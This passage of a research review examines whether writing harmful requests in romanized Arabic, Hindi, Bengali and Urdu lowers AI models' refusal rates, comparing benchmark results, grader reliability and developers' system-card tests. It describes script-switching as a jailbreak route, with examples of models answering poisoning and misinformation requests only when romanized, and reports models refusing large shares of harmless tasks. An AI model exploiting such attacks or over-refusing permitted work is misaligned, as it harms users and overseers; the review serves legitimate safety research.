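|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.4 | 40.1 | 38.2 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.4 | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0 | 24.6 | 25.4 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.5 | 26.9 | 33.6 | 33.2 |

When translating directly, Gemini 3 Flash scored about a seventh lower on romanized text than on native script, while the other three models in the table scored about a third lower. Working step by step closed or reversed the gap, but partly because all four models' scores in native script fell. They paraphrased more, so their translations matched the human wording less closely. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B clearly improved on romanized text. Jawad and colleagues report that native script still scored higher on two other measures of translation quality. Even so, the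 improvement in two models suggests that they can work out more of a romanized sentence than their direct translations show.

The same models did far better at the cruder task of deciding whether a sentence stated an opinion or a fact. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 66.2 out of 100 in Bengali script and 64.0 in Latin letters, although its translation score had dropped by a third. A model can evidently get the general sense of a romanized sentence while missing the details. If recognizing a harmful request is more like sorting opinions from facts than like translating, misreading should not cause many missed refusals in models at this level, and a large drop in refusals would need another explanation. But the comparison is uncertain, because a single overlooked word can decide whether a request is harmful.

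These tests used different tasks from the 2024 experiment, so they do not measure exactly how much comprehension has improved since then. But GPT-4 misunderstood between 29% and 61% of the romanized Arabic requests, whereas Gemini 3 lost 9% of its score on Urdu idioms and Gemini 3 Flash lost 14% on Bengali dialects. Poor comprehension is a plausible main reason why older and smaller models fail to refuse, but a less plausible one for the strongest models, at least in Urdu and Bengali.

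### Why the spelling makes reading harder

Jawad and colleagues think much of the problem is lost information. Bengali script distinguishes sounds, such as long and short vowels, that Latin spelling often merges. To test whether this information could be restored, they converted romanized sentences back into Bengali script using fixed rules. Gemini scored 62.1 out of 100 on the original Bengali, 57.8 on the romanized text and 55.6 on the converted text. They conclude that the missing distinctions could not be recovered.

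This conclusion is too strong. A rule converts each letter regardless of the sentence, while a reader who knows the language can often tell from context which word the writer meant. This conversion failed to restore the meaning in the experiment, but a model with more training could still do so.

The number of tokens is another possible cause, but the evidence conflicts. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that its model's tokenizer uses 1.84 times as many tokens per word for romanized text as for native script, averaged over eight Indian languages. The ratio is 1.59 for Bengali, 1.66 for Hindi and 2.58 for Tamil. The romanized samples followed a strict scheme, so casual spelling could give different ratios.

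In other models, however, Jawad and colleagues found that romanized Bengali generally took no more tokens per character than Bengali script, and often fewer. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) cites an earlier project, RomanSetu, that romanized text for models trained mainly on English. Romanizing the text cut the number of tokens by a factor of two to four, and the models matched their native-script performance on a range of tasks. A high token count therefore can't be the general reason that models misread romanized text. How the words split may still matter, since Jawad and colleagues found larger losses on sentences that broke into unusually many tokens, at least in the four open models they had trained further.

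Researchers also disagree about what happens inside the models. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* finds that models use largely separate sets of internal units for the two scripts. This holds even for Russian, which the models translate almost as well from Latin letters as from Cyrillic. But *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey of research on transliteration, describes experiments in which models represented the same concepts identically in both scripts.

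If a model maps both scripts to the same internal concepts, it should tend to refuse the harmful romanized requests it understands. If it represents the scripts separately, it could understand a romanized request but fail to refuse it, because it learned to refuse such requests only in native script.

### Writing romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada

Tests of how well models write romanized text offer less direct evidence about how well they understand it. Sharma and colleagues gave four models 142 English questions with their answers and asked for both in romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. They counted an output as a failure if it was empty, copied the English word for word, contained native script or repeated itself endlessly. Native speakers also rated a smaller sample on naturalness, grammar, word choice, tone and usability.

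| Model | Failures: Hindi (of 142) | Failures: Telugu (of 142) | Failures: Kannada (of 142) | Native-speaker rating (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 25 | 19 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4 | 16 | 20 | 4.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly failed by switching to native script, sometimes for whole paragraphs. Qwen3.5-35B mostly returned the English text unchanged. Every model had the fewest failures in Hindi except GPT-5.5, which had none in Hindi or Telugu. Sharma and colleagues attribute the better results in Hindi to the larger amount of romanized Hindi available for training.

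Standard automatic metrics missed many of these failures because they measure how close an answer is in meaning to the English original. A word-for-word English copy fails the task completely but scored a perfect 1.00, whereas Qwen's genuine attempts at romanized Telugu averaged 0.67. Answers containing full paragraphs of native script still scored between 0.80 and 0.84. The researchers corrected for this by scoring every failed answer zero. Even then, the average scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 differed by only 0.004, although native speakers rated GPT-5.5 higher by 1.43 points.

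That last comparison is weaker than it looks. The ratings cover 72 answers from four models, and only one person rated each language. The researchers also chose many of those answers because they looked problematic, whereas the automatic scores are averages over all the answers.

A model can also understand a language it writes badly, so Qwen's failures in Kannada do not prove that it would misunderstand a Kannada request. Instructions may matter too, because a user who writes in romanized Telugu has not necessarily asked for a reply in the same spelling.

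The study gives a reason to be careful with safety tests that use a language model to grade the answers. Sharma and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 score the sample, and its scores differed from the native speakers' by about 4 points out of 12 on average. It gave one answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash 10.4 points, while the native speaker gave it 3. A grader with errors this large could score a garbled romanized answer as useful, and the test would then count it as harmful help.

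## The view that romanization does not make models more dangerous

Romanization could lower refusal rates without adding much danger if the answers that replace refusals are useless, or if newer models seldom help with harmful requests in any script. Al Ghanim and colleagues' results for Arabizi with digits fit this view, but GPT-4's answers to their other two romanized versions do not.

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) goes further and reports that attacks on language models succeed much less often when written in Latin letters. This is not strong evidence, because the paper's success rate mostly counts something other than harmful answers.

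### Attacks in twelve South Asian languages

IndicJR is a set of 45,216 prompts in twelve languages, including Hindi, Urdu and Bengali but not Arabic. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri sent them to twelve models, including GPT-4o, Grok-4 and several open models. To test the effect of spelling, they used a transliteration program from the Indian research group AI4Bharat and compared three versions: native script, Latin letters, and a mixture with some lines in each. "Mixed" here refers to scripts, not languages.

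The attacks' success rate, averaged over models and languages, fell from 0.755 in native script to 0.416 in Latin letters and 0.488 in mixed script. Both rates were lower than in native script for all twelve languages. The drop in Latin letters was largest for Urdu and smallest for Tamil.

| Language | Native script | Romanized | Mixed scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.750 | 0.394 | 0.505 |
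| Bengali | 0.767 | 0.410 | 0.566 |
| Urdu | 0.800 | 0.369 | 0.364 |
| Tamil | 0.679 | 0.448 | 0.575 |

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri introduce this result with a request about explosives in Odia, a language of eastern India. They write that several models answered it unsafely in Odia script but models often refused the romanized version. They give no counts for this example, and the average drop of 0.34 they cite beside it comes from very different prompts.

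### What counted as a successful attack

About 88% of the prompts in IndicJR are harmless tasks built on Wikipedia passages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri wrapped these tasks in adversarial instructions, such as pressure to take on a role or use a particular output format. Most of these tasks required the model to reply in a fixed structure, with a decision to refuse, comply or abstain and a short justification. A decision to comply counted as a successful attack, and a reply that broke the structure counted as an abstention.

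In one published Odia example, the prompt specifies a format and then gives two sentences about how doors protect a house. The model complied, and its justification mentioned geography and population. This counted as a successful attack under the scoring rules, although the model revealed nothing dangerous and had apparently misread the passage.

The rate of 0.755 therefore means that models agreed to do mostly harmless tasks about three-quarters of the time. They agreed much less often when the tasks were in Latin letters. They may have refused, abstained or produced broken replies more often, but Pattnayak and Chowdhuri don't report how much each contributed to the drop. Any of the three would fail someone who wanted help with a Wikipedia passage.

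Models that complied less often with harmless tasks when told to drop their rules were not necessarily resisting that pressure better, because they also refused many harmless tasks that came with no pressure. When they had to use the fixed structure, GPT-4o refused 65% of these plain tasks and Llama 3.3 70B refused 92%. When they could answer in ordinary language, neither refused any. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri conclude that the required structure causes most of the excess refusals, which makes the structured results a poor guide to ordinary chat.

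In ordinary language, the models also complied with 93% to 100% of the wrapped tasks. IndicJR counts these as successful attacks too, although helping is usually the right response to a harmless task. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report no comparison of scripts for these answers.

### Problems in the scores

The scores for the structured replies also conflict. The next table shows the share of replies counted as successes, the share counted as abstentions, and how the success rate changed when the prompts were in Latin letters instead of native script.

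| Model | Success | Abstention | Change when romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.508 | 0.050 | −0.092 |
| Grok-3 | 0.620 | 0.163 | −0.441 |
| Grok-4 | 0.689 | 0.391 | −0.219 |
| Command R | 0.788 | 0.211 | −0.421 |
| Command A | 0.867 | 0.238 | −0.591 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.922 | 0.396 | −0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.978 | 0.208 | −0.425 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.978 | 0.207 | −0.333 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.580 | 0.369 | −0.353 |
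| Gemma 2 9B | 0.745 | 0.122 | −0.636 |
| Sarvam 1 | 0.959 | 0.849 | −0.001 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 0.904 | 0.645 | −0.015 |

The compliance and abstention shares add up to more than 1 for seven of the twelve models, and to 1.81 for Sarvam 1, even though a model cannot both comply and abstain in the same reply. An abstention that also contains unsafe words would count as both, but such words were far too rare to explain the excess.

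The success rate may leave out abstentions for some models. If so, the drop means that those models refused more often. If the rate instead covers all replies, a romanized prompt can lower it just by causing more broken replies.

Llama 3.3 70B's success rate is also inconsistent, at 0.978 in the main results but 0.45 in a comparison of full and shortened runs. Results for Sarvam 1 and Qwen 1.5 barely changed between scripts, which is only weak evidence that they handle romanized text well. Only 19% of Sarvam 1's replies had the required structure, so we can infer little from its results about how it treats any script.

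Pattnayak and Chowdhuri scored the replies with fixed rules, which avoids the errors that language models make when they grade romanized text. They had people check 600 of the automatic labels, and agreement was good. But the check covered only harmless tasks, so it tested how well the rules recognize refusals without testing how well they recognize harmful help. The caption to the per-language results also describes them as "distributed across languages but constrained to match reported aggregates", so they may not be separate measurements.

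### The prompts that were truly harmful

Only 1,860 of the 45,216 prompts, about 4%, are harmful requests. They concern chemical and biological dangers and illicit access, and include no adversarial instructions. Each language has 150 of these requests that require a structured reply and 5 that the model can answer freely.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri checked the structured replies for words on a list of unsafe terms and for a marker they planted in each prompt. No reply repeated the marker. Ten of the models used unsafe words in at most about 2% of replies, while Qwen 1.5 did so in 12% and Sarvam 1 in 39%. Between 12% and 21% of the free answers, depending on the model, had no recognizable refusal, based on only 60 prompts per model.

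These figures are hard to convert into a harmful compliance rate. An answer made up of a decision and a short justification has little room for dangerous detail, so a low count of unsafe words is not very reassuring. An answer can also contain no refusal without giving harmful help.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri don't report the results for harmful prompts by script, so IndicJR can't show whether romanization makes models comply with those prompts more often, less often or equally often. The drop from 0.755 to 0.416 comes entirely from the harmless tasks.

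### Correlations that point the other way

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also found correlations of about 0.3 between the change in the success rate and the share of Latin letters in the text, and present them as evidence that spelling has a systematic effect. These correlations are fairly weak, since 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The correlation is also positive, which is the opposite of what the averages suggest. Since the change is usually a drop, and so a negative number, a positive correlation means that text with more Latin letters tended to have a smaller drop. On average, however, text entirely in Latin letters had a larger drop than text with only some lines in Latin letters.

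Both findings can be true, because the averages compare versions of the same tasks while the correlations compare different groups of tasks, languages and models. For example, some prompts put English instructions around a passage in an Indian language. The English would increase the share of Latin letters and might also make the prompt easier to read, which would make the drop smaller. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri don't test this explanation.

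They also report correlations of about −0.3 with the number of bytes per character. Computers usually store a Latin letter in one byte and a letter of a South Asian script in two or three, so this largely repeats the measure for Latin letters.

The correlations do not support their suggestion that romanized text lowers the success rate because it splits into more tokens. The correlation with tokens per character is positive but only about 0.1, so the success rate dropped slightly less where text split into more tokens.

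IndicJR provides evidence that Latin letters do not always make models more permissive. In all twelve languages, models on average accepted fewer harmless tasks when a program had romanized them. Romanization would reduce the danger if acceptance of harmful requests fell equally, but a model that refuses or misreads a harmless task might still help with a harmful one. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri acknowledge that their standardized spelling may differ from what people type.

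### Newer models and informal Arabic

The claim that newer models rarely give harmful answers in any script has better evidence, though most of it comes from tests in native script. For *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had Arabic speakers write 24,051 prompts in standard Arabic and in the dialects of Syria, Egypt, Algeria, Palestine and Morocco. The researchers sent a sample of 500 to seven models and had GPT-5.2 label each answer safe or unsafe.

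| Model | Unsafe answers (of 500) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 23 | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 2.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8 | 1.6% |
| Fanar v2 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 1 | 0.2% |

Zaghouani and colleagues don't mention romanized prompts, and all the examples they publish are in Arabic script. Their results are therefore a baseline for Arabic script but aren't evidence about Arabizi.

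The baseline is still useful because people usually write Arabizi in dialect. If models had often given harmful answers to dialect in Arabic script, a similar result for Arabizi could have come from the dialect rather than the spelling. On these figures, dialect alone does not seem to cause many harmful answers, although Zaghouani and colleagues report only one rate per model, without separating the dialects.

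A low rate of harmful help in native script does not guarantee a low rate in Latin letters. GPT-4's rate in standard Arabic was within the range in the table, but it rose about fivefold when Al Ghanim and colleagues transliterated the requests. Someone who thinks romanization adds little danger could reply that a fivefold increase would take Claude Sonnet 4.6 only from 0.6% to about 3%. But nobody has shown that a newer model's rate would rise fivefold. The increase could be larger, or there could be almost none, as for one model in a paired test of harmful Bengali requests.

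The rates may also be too low. A person relabelled 242 of the answers and disagreed with GPT-5.2 on about 54, usually because GPT-5.2 had passed an answer that the person considered unsafe. GPT-5.2 marked only 60 of all 3,500 answers as unsafe, so if the 242 were typical, the true rates would be several times higher. But Zaghouani and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 242, which may have included an unusual number of difficult cases. They describe their rates as conservative estimates.

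When a model misunderstands a request, its response is also labeled safe, so the table doesn't show whether the weaker models recognized the requests as harmful or simply failed to help with some of them.

### Developers' own tests

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes the model's abilities and the safety tests they ran. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports safety test results in seven languages, including Hindi and Arabic. One test measures how often the model gives a harmless response to a harmful request, and another measures how often it refuses a harmless request.

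| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests: English | Arabic | Hindi | Refusals of harmless requests: English | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.64% | 97.90% | 98.06% | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.00% | 98.93% | 99.32% | 0.25% | 0.49% | 0.83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.37% | 99.71% | 99.59% | 0.39% | 1.09% | 1.11% |

All three models did slightly better on harmful requests in Arabic and Hindi than in English. Part of the difference may be general caution, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 also refused harmless requests about three times as often in Hindi as in English, though still rarely. The results make it unlikely that these models are seriously unsafe in Hindi or Arabic as such, at least for straightforward requests.

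In presenting these results, Anthropic does not state which script the prompts used. They were probably in native script, because that is what a language name alone usually means in such tests. If so, the tests did not cover romanized Hindi or Arabizi. If some prompts were romanized, the averages would not show how the models did on those prompts.

The tests are also fairly easy for current models, which score close to the maximum in every language. Anthropic has a harder version, with harmful requests that hide their purpose better and harmless ones that look more suspicious, but it ran that version only in English. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model refused fewer harmless requests in the harder version than in the standard one. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the harder version used only English and had no category about explosives. Results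 from the harder version therefore can't replace results in other languages, let alone in romanized text.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, covers the same 16 subjects and seven languages, which do not include Urdu or Bengali. Anthropic gives only overall rates this time, so the results for Hindi and Arabic can no longer be seen separately. Without a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), 94.67% of responses to harmful requests were harmless. With the system prompt Anthropic uses on its website, 99.53% were.

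That difference is larger than any between languages in the April results. A romanized request could therefore be more dangerous through a developer's API, where other companies write their own instructions, than on the developer's website. Anthropic also ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in practice, so the results don't show whether separate filters recognize harmful text in either script.

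The main test in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 uses difficult conversations that represent problems in real use, chosen because earlier models had handled them poorly. If OpenAI's users write in romanized Hindi or Arabizi, the test could include such conversations, with more natural spelling than a transliteration program produces. But scores broken down only by type of forbidden content would not show how the model did on the romanized conversations.

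OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* includes results by language that measure knowledge rather than refusals. On a multiple-choice test, the larger of two general-purpose open models scored 82.7% in Arabic, 80.9% in Bengali and 82.2% in Hindi, compared with 83.0% in German. A model with scores this close should have little trouble understanding ordinary requests in the three languages. But the questions are harmless, so the scores can't show whether it would refuse a harmful request in any of them. The results also don't compare the same questions in native script and Latin letters.

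## When refusals fall, do harmful answers rise?

*BanglaShield* (October 2026) tested models on paired Bengali prompts and scored how much harmful help the responses gave separately from whether they were appropriate. When prompts were in Latin letters, models responded appropriately much less often, but on average they gave slightly less harmful help.

### 1,351 unsafe prompts in three forms

The researchers collected 10,245 Bengali prompts from six public sources. Five are sets of safety tests, mostly translated or adapted from English. The sixth is a collection of bad product reviews, which the researchers turned into harmless questions to customer support. They set aside 2,049 prompts for testing, including 1,351 unsafe ones in three classes:

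- 314 offensive prompts, which express insults or prejudice but don't ask for harmful help
- 538 harmful prompts, which ask for help that carries a low or medium risk
- 499 severe prompts, which ask for help that could have grave consequences.

Every prompt exists in Bengali script, in Latin letters and in a code-mixed version. Six models answered all 1,351 unsafe prompts in each form, which gave 24,318 answers. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged each answer separately, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 decided the cases where their verdicts differed.

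The judges decided whether each answer was appropriate for the prompt's class. That normally meant a useful answer for an offensive prompt, and a refusal, a safe alternative, or information strictly limited to reducing harm for a harmful or severe one. The judges also recorded whether the model complied with each request. The study's harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful and severe prompts with which a model complied.

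Averaged over the six models, appropriate responses fell from 78.3% in Bengali script to 68.0% in Latin letters, while harmful compliance fell slightly, from 35.8% to 34.0%.

### Four models complied more, and two complied less

Harmful compliance rose in some models and fell in others, and the average combines the two. The group averages in this table are new calculations from each model's published rates.

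| Model | Harmful compliance: Bengali script | Code-mixed | Romanized | Appropriate answers to offensive prompts: Bengali script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2% | 47.5% | 53.0% | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3% | 23.3% | 29.6% | 76.4% | 73.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3% | 37.2% | 41.1% | 80.3% | 79.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.2% | 41.1% | 40.5% | 81.5% | 85.4% |
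| Average of these four | 35.8% | 37.3% | 41.1% | 80.7% | 80.5% |
| Command A+ | 32.0% | 34.9% | 17.8% | 71.0% | 25.2% |
| TigerLLM (9B) | 39.8% | 35.4% | 21.9% | 75.8% | 32.8% |
| Average of these two | 35.9% | 35.2% | 19.9% | 73.4% | 29.0% |

In Bengali script, the first four models complied about as often as Command A+ and TigerLLM. In Latin letters, average compliance rose by about 5 points for the first four models but fell by 16 for the other two, enough to outweigh all four rises.

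The average depends heavily on which models the researchers include. If they had tested a second model like GPT-4.1 mini instead of TigerLLM, the overall rate would have risen by 2 to 3 points instead of falling by 2.

On the 1,037 harmful and severe prompts, GPT-4.1 mini complied with about 91 more requests in Latin letters than in Bengali script. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with about 55 more, Llama 4 Maverick with 39 and Gemma 4 with 34. The researchers give no margins of error. If the prompts in the two scripts were separate samples, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 4 percentage points, or roughly 40 requests, so the rises for Llama and Gemma are less certain than the other two. The real margin is probably narrower, because the models received the same requests in both scripts.

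Responses to the offensive prompts suggest that the models diverged because some understood romanized text better than others. The four models that complied more still answered offensive prompts about as well in Latin letters, so they evidently understood much of the text. Command A+ and TigerLLM mostly stopped giving appropriate answers. The researchers infer that these two models failed to understand the romanized prompts, rather than recognizing them as harmful.

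The answers to the more serious prompts support that reading. When harmful and severe prompts were written in Latin letters, about 69% of Command A+'s answers were appropriate and 18% complied, so at least 13% did neither. For TigerLLM, at least 10% did neither. Answers to a different question from the one asked would fall into this group. In Bengali script, the appropriate and compliant shares add up to more than 100% for every model because the judges sometimes recorded an answer as both.

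For the four models that complied more, appropriate answers to harmful and severe prompts fell by about 10 points, while compliance rose by about 5. Because the two scores overlap, they don't show exactly what replaced the lost appropriate answers. In some cases it was plainly harmful help. GPT-4.1 mini refused a request about poisoning an animal when it was written in Bengali script or code-mixed, but gave a specific answer when it was written in Latin letters. It also wrote political misinformation when asked in Latin letters, but refused the same request in Bengali script. The researchers picked these examples, so they don't show how common such cases are, but an answer that fits the request so closely is hard to explain as a misreading.

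Harmful answers rose for four of the six models, as the coverage explanation predicts, though by much less than the table's highest rates might suggest. The differences between models were larger than these increases. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied less often in Latin letters than any of the other five did in Bengali script.

### Models that missed the risk did not always help

The same models also labelled the test prompts as safe, offensive, harmful or severe. The next table shows how often they labelled an unsafe prompt as safe and how their harmful compliance changed.

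| Model | Unsafe prompts labelled safe: Bengali script | Romanized | Change in harmful compliance when romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8% | 61.2% | +8.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 54.4% | +5.3 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2% | 60.7% | +3.8 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 49.1% | +3.3 points |
| Command A+ | 49.2% | 87.8% | −14.2 points |
| TigerLLM (9B) | 47.6% | 67.4% | −17.9 points |

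Command A+ labelled nearly nine in ten unsafe romanized prompts as safe, yet it had the lowest harmful compliance rate of any model in any form. TigerLLM labelled the second-largest share of these prompts as safe and had the second-lowest compliance rate. If greater caution had lowered these models' compliance, they should have labelled more prompts as unsafe.

The researchers report a strong correlation, 0.84, between how well a model labelled prompts in a given written form and how often it responded appropriately to them. They conclude that when a written form makes risk harder for a model to recognize, the model's responses also get worse. This is true of appropriate responses, which include useful answers to offensive prompts, but it doesn't extend to harmful answers. A model that can't understand a prompt labels it and responds to it badly, but doesn't necessarily give the user anything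 dangerous.

When the models mislabelled a prompt, they also mostly rated it as less harmful than it was. They recognized only 12.3% of severe prompts as severe in Bengali script, and about half that share in Latin letters. They labelled fewer than 1% of the safe prompts as unsafe in Bengali script. But 576 of the 698 safe prompts came from the product reviews, and the models recognized nearly all of those as safe in every form.

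### Code-mixing had a smaller effect

Mixing languages worsened responses much less than changing the script did. On the code-mixed prompts, appropriate responses averaged 77.0%, just over a percentage point lower than in Bengali script, and harmful compliance averaged 36.6%, less than a point higher. Individual models varied more. Gemma 4 complied about as often with code-mixed prompts as with romanized ones, while TigerLLM complied with code-mixed prompts less often than with those in Bengali script.

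The code-mixed prompts in *BanglaShield* are unlike most Banglish. A program replaced about 40% of the words in each prompt with English, Hindi or Urdu words in their own scripts, so most of the text stayed in Bengali script. This helps separate the effect of code-mixing from that of romanization, and it suggests that romanization accounts for most of the loss. But the program replaced words one at a time and sometimes broke the grammar. *BanglaShield* also didn't test prompts that were both romanized and mixed with English, which is how many people write.

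Banerjee and colleagues found a far larger effect in three small models. For mixed Bengali, the share of harmful answers rose from 3% to 65% in one model, from 20% to 64% in another and from 41% to 59% in the third. But they used English as the baseline, whereas *BanglaShield* used Bengali, and their published Bengali and Hindi examples use Latin letters.

Banerjee and colleagues also tried replacing only a few words of an English question. When they translated only the most toxic word into Bengali, 28% of one model's answers were harmful, compared with 64% for the fully mixed question. With two words translated, the figure was 18%, about the same as for the original English. A few foreign words evidently have less effect than a whole sentence in another language, which may partly explain why word swaps did so little in *BanglaShield*.

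Informal style is another possible cause, because people who write in Latin letters usually write casually. Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026), in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, tested 18 models on 879 prompts about crimes and harms in Bangladesh. They wrote some versions in the style of a newspaper investigation and others in chatty Bengali mixed with English. Models gave unsafe or partly unsafe answers to 63.3% of the formal prompts but only 45.8% of the chatty ones. The versions also differ in their stated purpose, and a journalist's inquiry may seem more legitimate than a friend's plea. Even so, the result gives no reason to think casual Bengali makes models more willing to help with harm.

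*BanglaShield* includes 108 of Islam and colleagues' prompts in its test set. The rate of appropriate responses to these was 53.9% in Bengali script and 53.1% in Latin letters. On prompts from MultiJail, a test set translated from English, the rate fell from 83.3% to 64.0%. The average effect of romanization therefore also depends on where the prompts come from. Refusals may have less room to fall on requests that models already handle badly.

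### How reliable the compliance scores are

The two judges agreed on whether a response was appropriate in 81.9% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.56, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is only moderate agreement, but native speakers find the task hard too. When Islam and colleagues had two native speakers judge whether 300 answers to the study's prompts were unsafe, kappa was 0.586.

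The judges agreed much less on compliance, giving the same yes-or-no answer for only 48.2% of responses, about as often as two coin tosses would match. They interpreted the question differently when a model helped in part or redirected the user, and sometimes marked a response as compliant while rating the amount of help as zero. Any disagreement sent a response to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed 70.6% of all responses. The harmful compliance rates therefore depend largely on how one model interpreted "complied", so the researchers use appropriateness as their main measure.

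On a four-step scale of how much help each answer gave, between 5% and 22% of the answers to harmful and severe prompts reached the top two steps, meaning material or directly usable help. So a rate of 35% also doesn't mean that a third of the answers were dangerous.

Some of the prompts may be mislabeled. The researchers didn't label each prompt individually but used rules to assign labels based on the original test sets' categories. One rule puts every mental health prompt from XSafety, a multilingual test set, in the harmful class, where the right response is a refusal or a safe alternative. A supportive answer to someone worried about a friend could then count as harmful compliance. XSafety supplies 280 of the 538 prompts in this class, but mental health is only one of the seven categories they come from. If the class includes such prompts, part of the fall in harmful compliance for Command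 A+ and TigerLLM may be a loss of good advice.

Each prompt has the same label in every form, so a wrong label should affect the overall level of compliance more than the difference between scripts. Errors in judging the answers could affect that difference. If the models tended to reply in the script of the prompt and the judges overrated poor romanized answers, as Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes did in Sharma and colleagues' study, the rise in harmful compliance would look larger than it was.

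The romanized prompts may also contain errors. A translation model based on Gemma produced them, and nobody checked its output. The average length stayed at 23.6 words and no Bengali characters remained, but neither fact shows that every word was preserved. If an error made a request harmless, a model's help with it would still count toward the harmful compliance rate.

### A smaller test in Bengali

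Hassan and Hossain (2026), in *BanglaVeilGuard*, also compared models' responses to Bengali prompts in the two scripts. They counted an attack as successful whenever a program found no refusal or redirection in the answer, so their success rate measures non-refusal.

| Model | Unsafe prompts not refused: Bengali script | Romanized | Harmless prompts refused: Bengali script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
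| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.8% | 93.8% | 0% | 6.7% |
| TigerLLM-9B | 56.2% | 37.5% | 13.3% | 60.0% |
| TigerLLM-1B | 87.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| BanglaLLama (3B) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TituLLM (3B) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are based on 16 unsafe prompts and 15 harmless ones in each script. For example, the number of prompts that TigerLLM-9B did not refuse fell from 9 to 6. The other four models' non-refusal rates were so close to the maximum in Bengali script that they had little or no room to rise.

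The figure for Claude Opus 4.8 is very unlikely to measure how often it gave harmful help. Hassan and Hossain cut its answers off after 128 tokens, which they suggest may have removed some refusals before the program could find them. Some of the prompts also aren't very dangerous. One that they label unsafe only asks how the model is protected against people extracting its hidden instructions. A polite reply to it would count as a successful attack, and a small model that wrote only nonsense would score 100%.

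*BanglaShield* and Hassan and Hossain both tested TigerLLM-9B, and in both studies it gave less help when prompts were in Latin letters, whether they were harmful or harmless. *BanglaShield* attributes this to poor understanding, while Hassan and Hossain's program recorded refusals. Both could be right if the model apologized for not understanding and the program counted the apology as a refusal.

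### The closest test in Hindi

The nearest equivalent for Hindi measures a step before the harmful answer. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help with it. A model could decline at once, or open the page and then decide whether to help. The researchers converted the Hindi requests from Devanagari into Latin letters and recorded how often four commercial models opened the page.

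| Model | Page opened: Devanagari | Romanized |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7% | 67.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.1% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.9% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.9% | 47.0% |
| Average | 43.4% | 69.7% |

The average rose by 26 points, and writing Chinese requests in pinyin had a similar effect. All four models became less likely to stop a harmful request at the first opportunity. But opening a page doesn't in itself give harmful help, and Nawal and colleagues don't report by script what the models wrote afterwards.

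With Devanagari requests, about 65% of the answers that followed an opened page were harmful. The models opened many more pages for romanized requests, so that share would have to fall to about 40% for harmful answers not to rise overall. Such a large fall is possible. When requests were in Haitian Creole, Gemini 2.5 Flash opened every page, but only 44.4% of its answers were harmful, compared with 73.5% in English.

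Nawal and colleagues compared languages rather than scripts and found the same split between models as *BanglaShield*. Four small open models understood only about a third of requests in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. After the models opened a page, their harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in those languages. They refused no more often than in English, but their share of failed answers rose from 8% to 22%. The four commercial models understood nearly all the requests in Hindi and Chinese. Their harmful answers rose from 46.5% in English to 67.2%, and their refusals fell from 48% to 28%.

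The Hindi script comparison has no harmless romanized requests, so it can't show whether the models failed to recognize the harm or opened the link to make sense of a confusing message. The spelling may also have been harder for the models to read than the spelling in real messages. The researchers used ITRANS, a strict transliteration scheme that marks certain sounds with capital letters in the middle of words, which hardly anyone does in a chat.

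## Does the gap remain when the model has understood the message?

If requests the model misread are excluded, the gap in refusals should remain under the coverage explanation but mostly disappear under the comprehension explanation. A direct test would use the same harmful requests in both scripts, confirm separately that the model understood each version, and then compare refusals.

The best-controlled comparison of this kind uses medical messages instead of harmful requests. On messages that a model had understood in both scripts, it still scored about 4 points out of 100 lower when the message was in Latin letters. Two of the six languages account for most of that gap.

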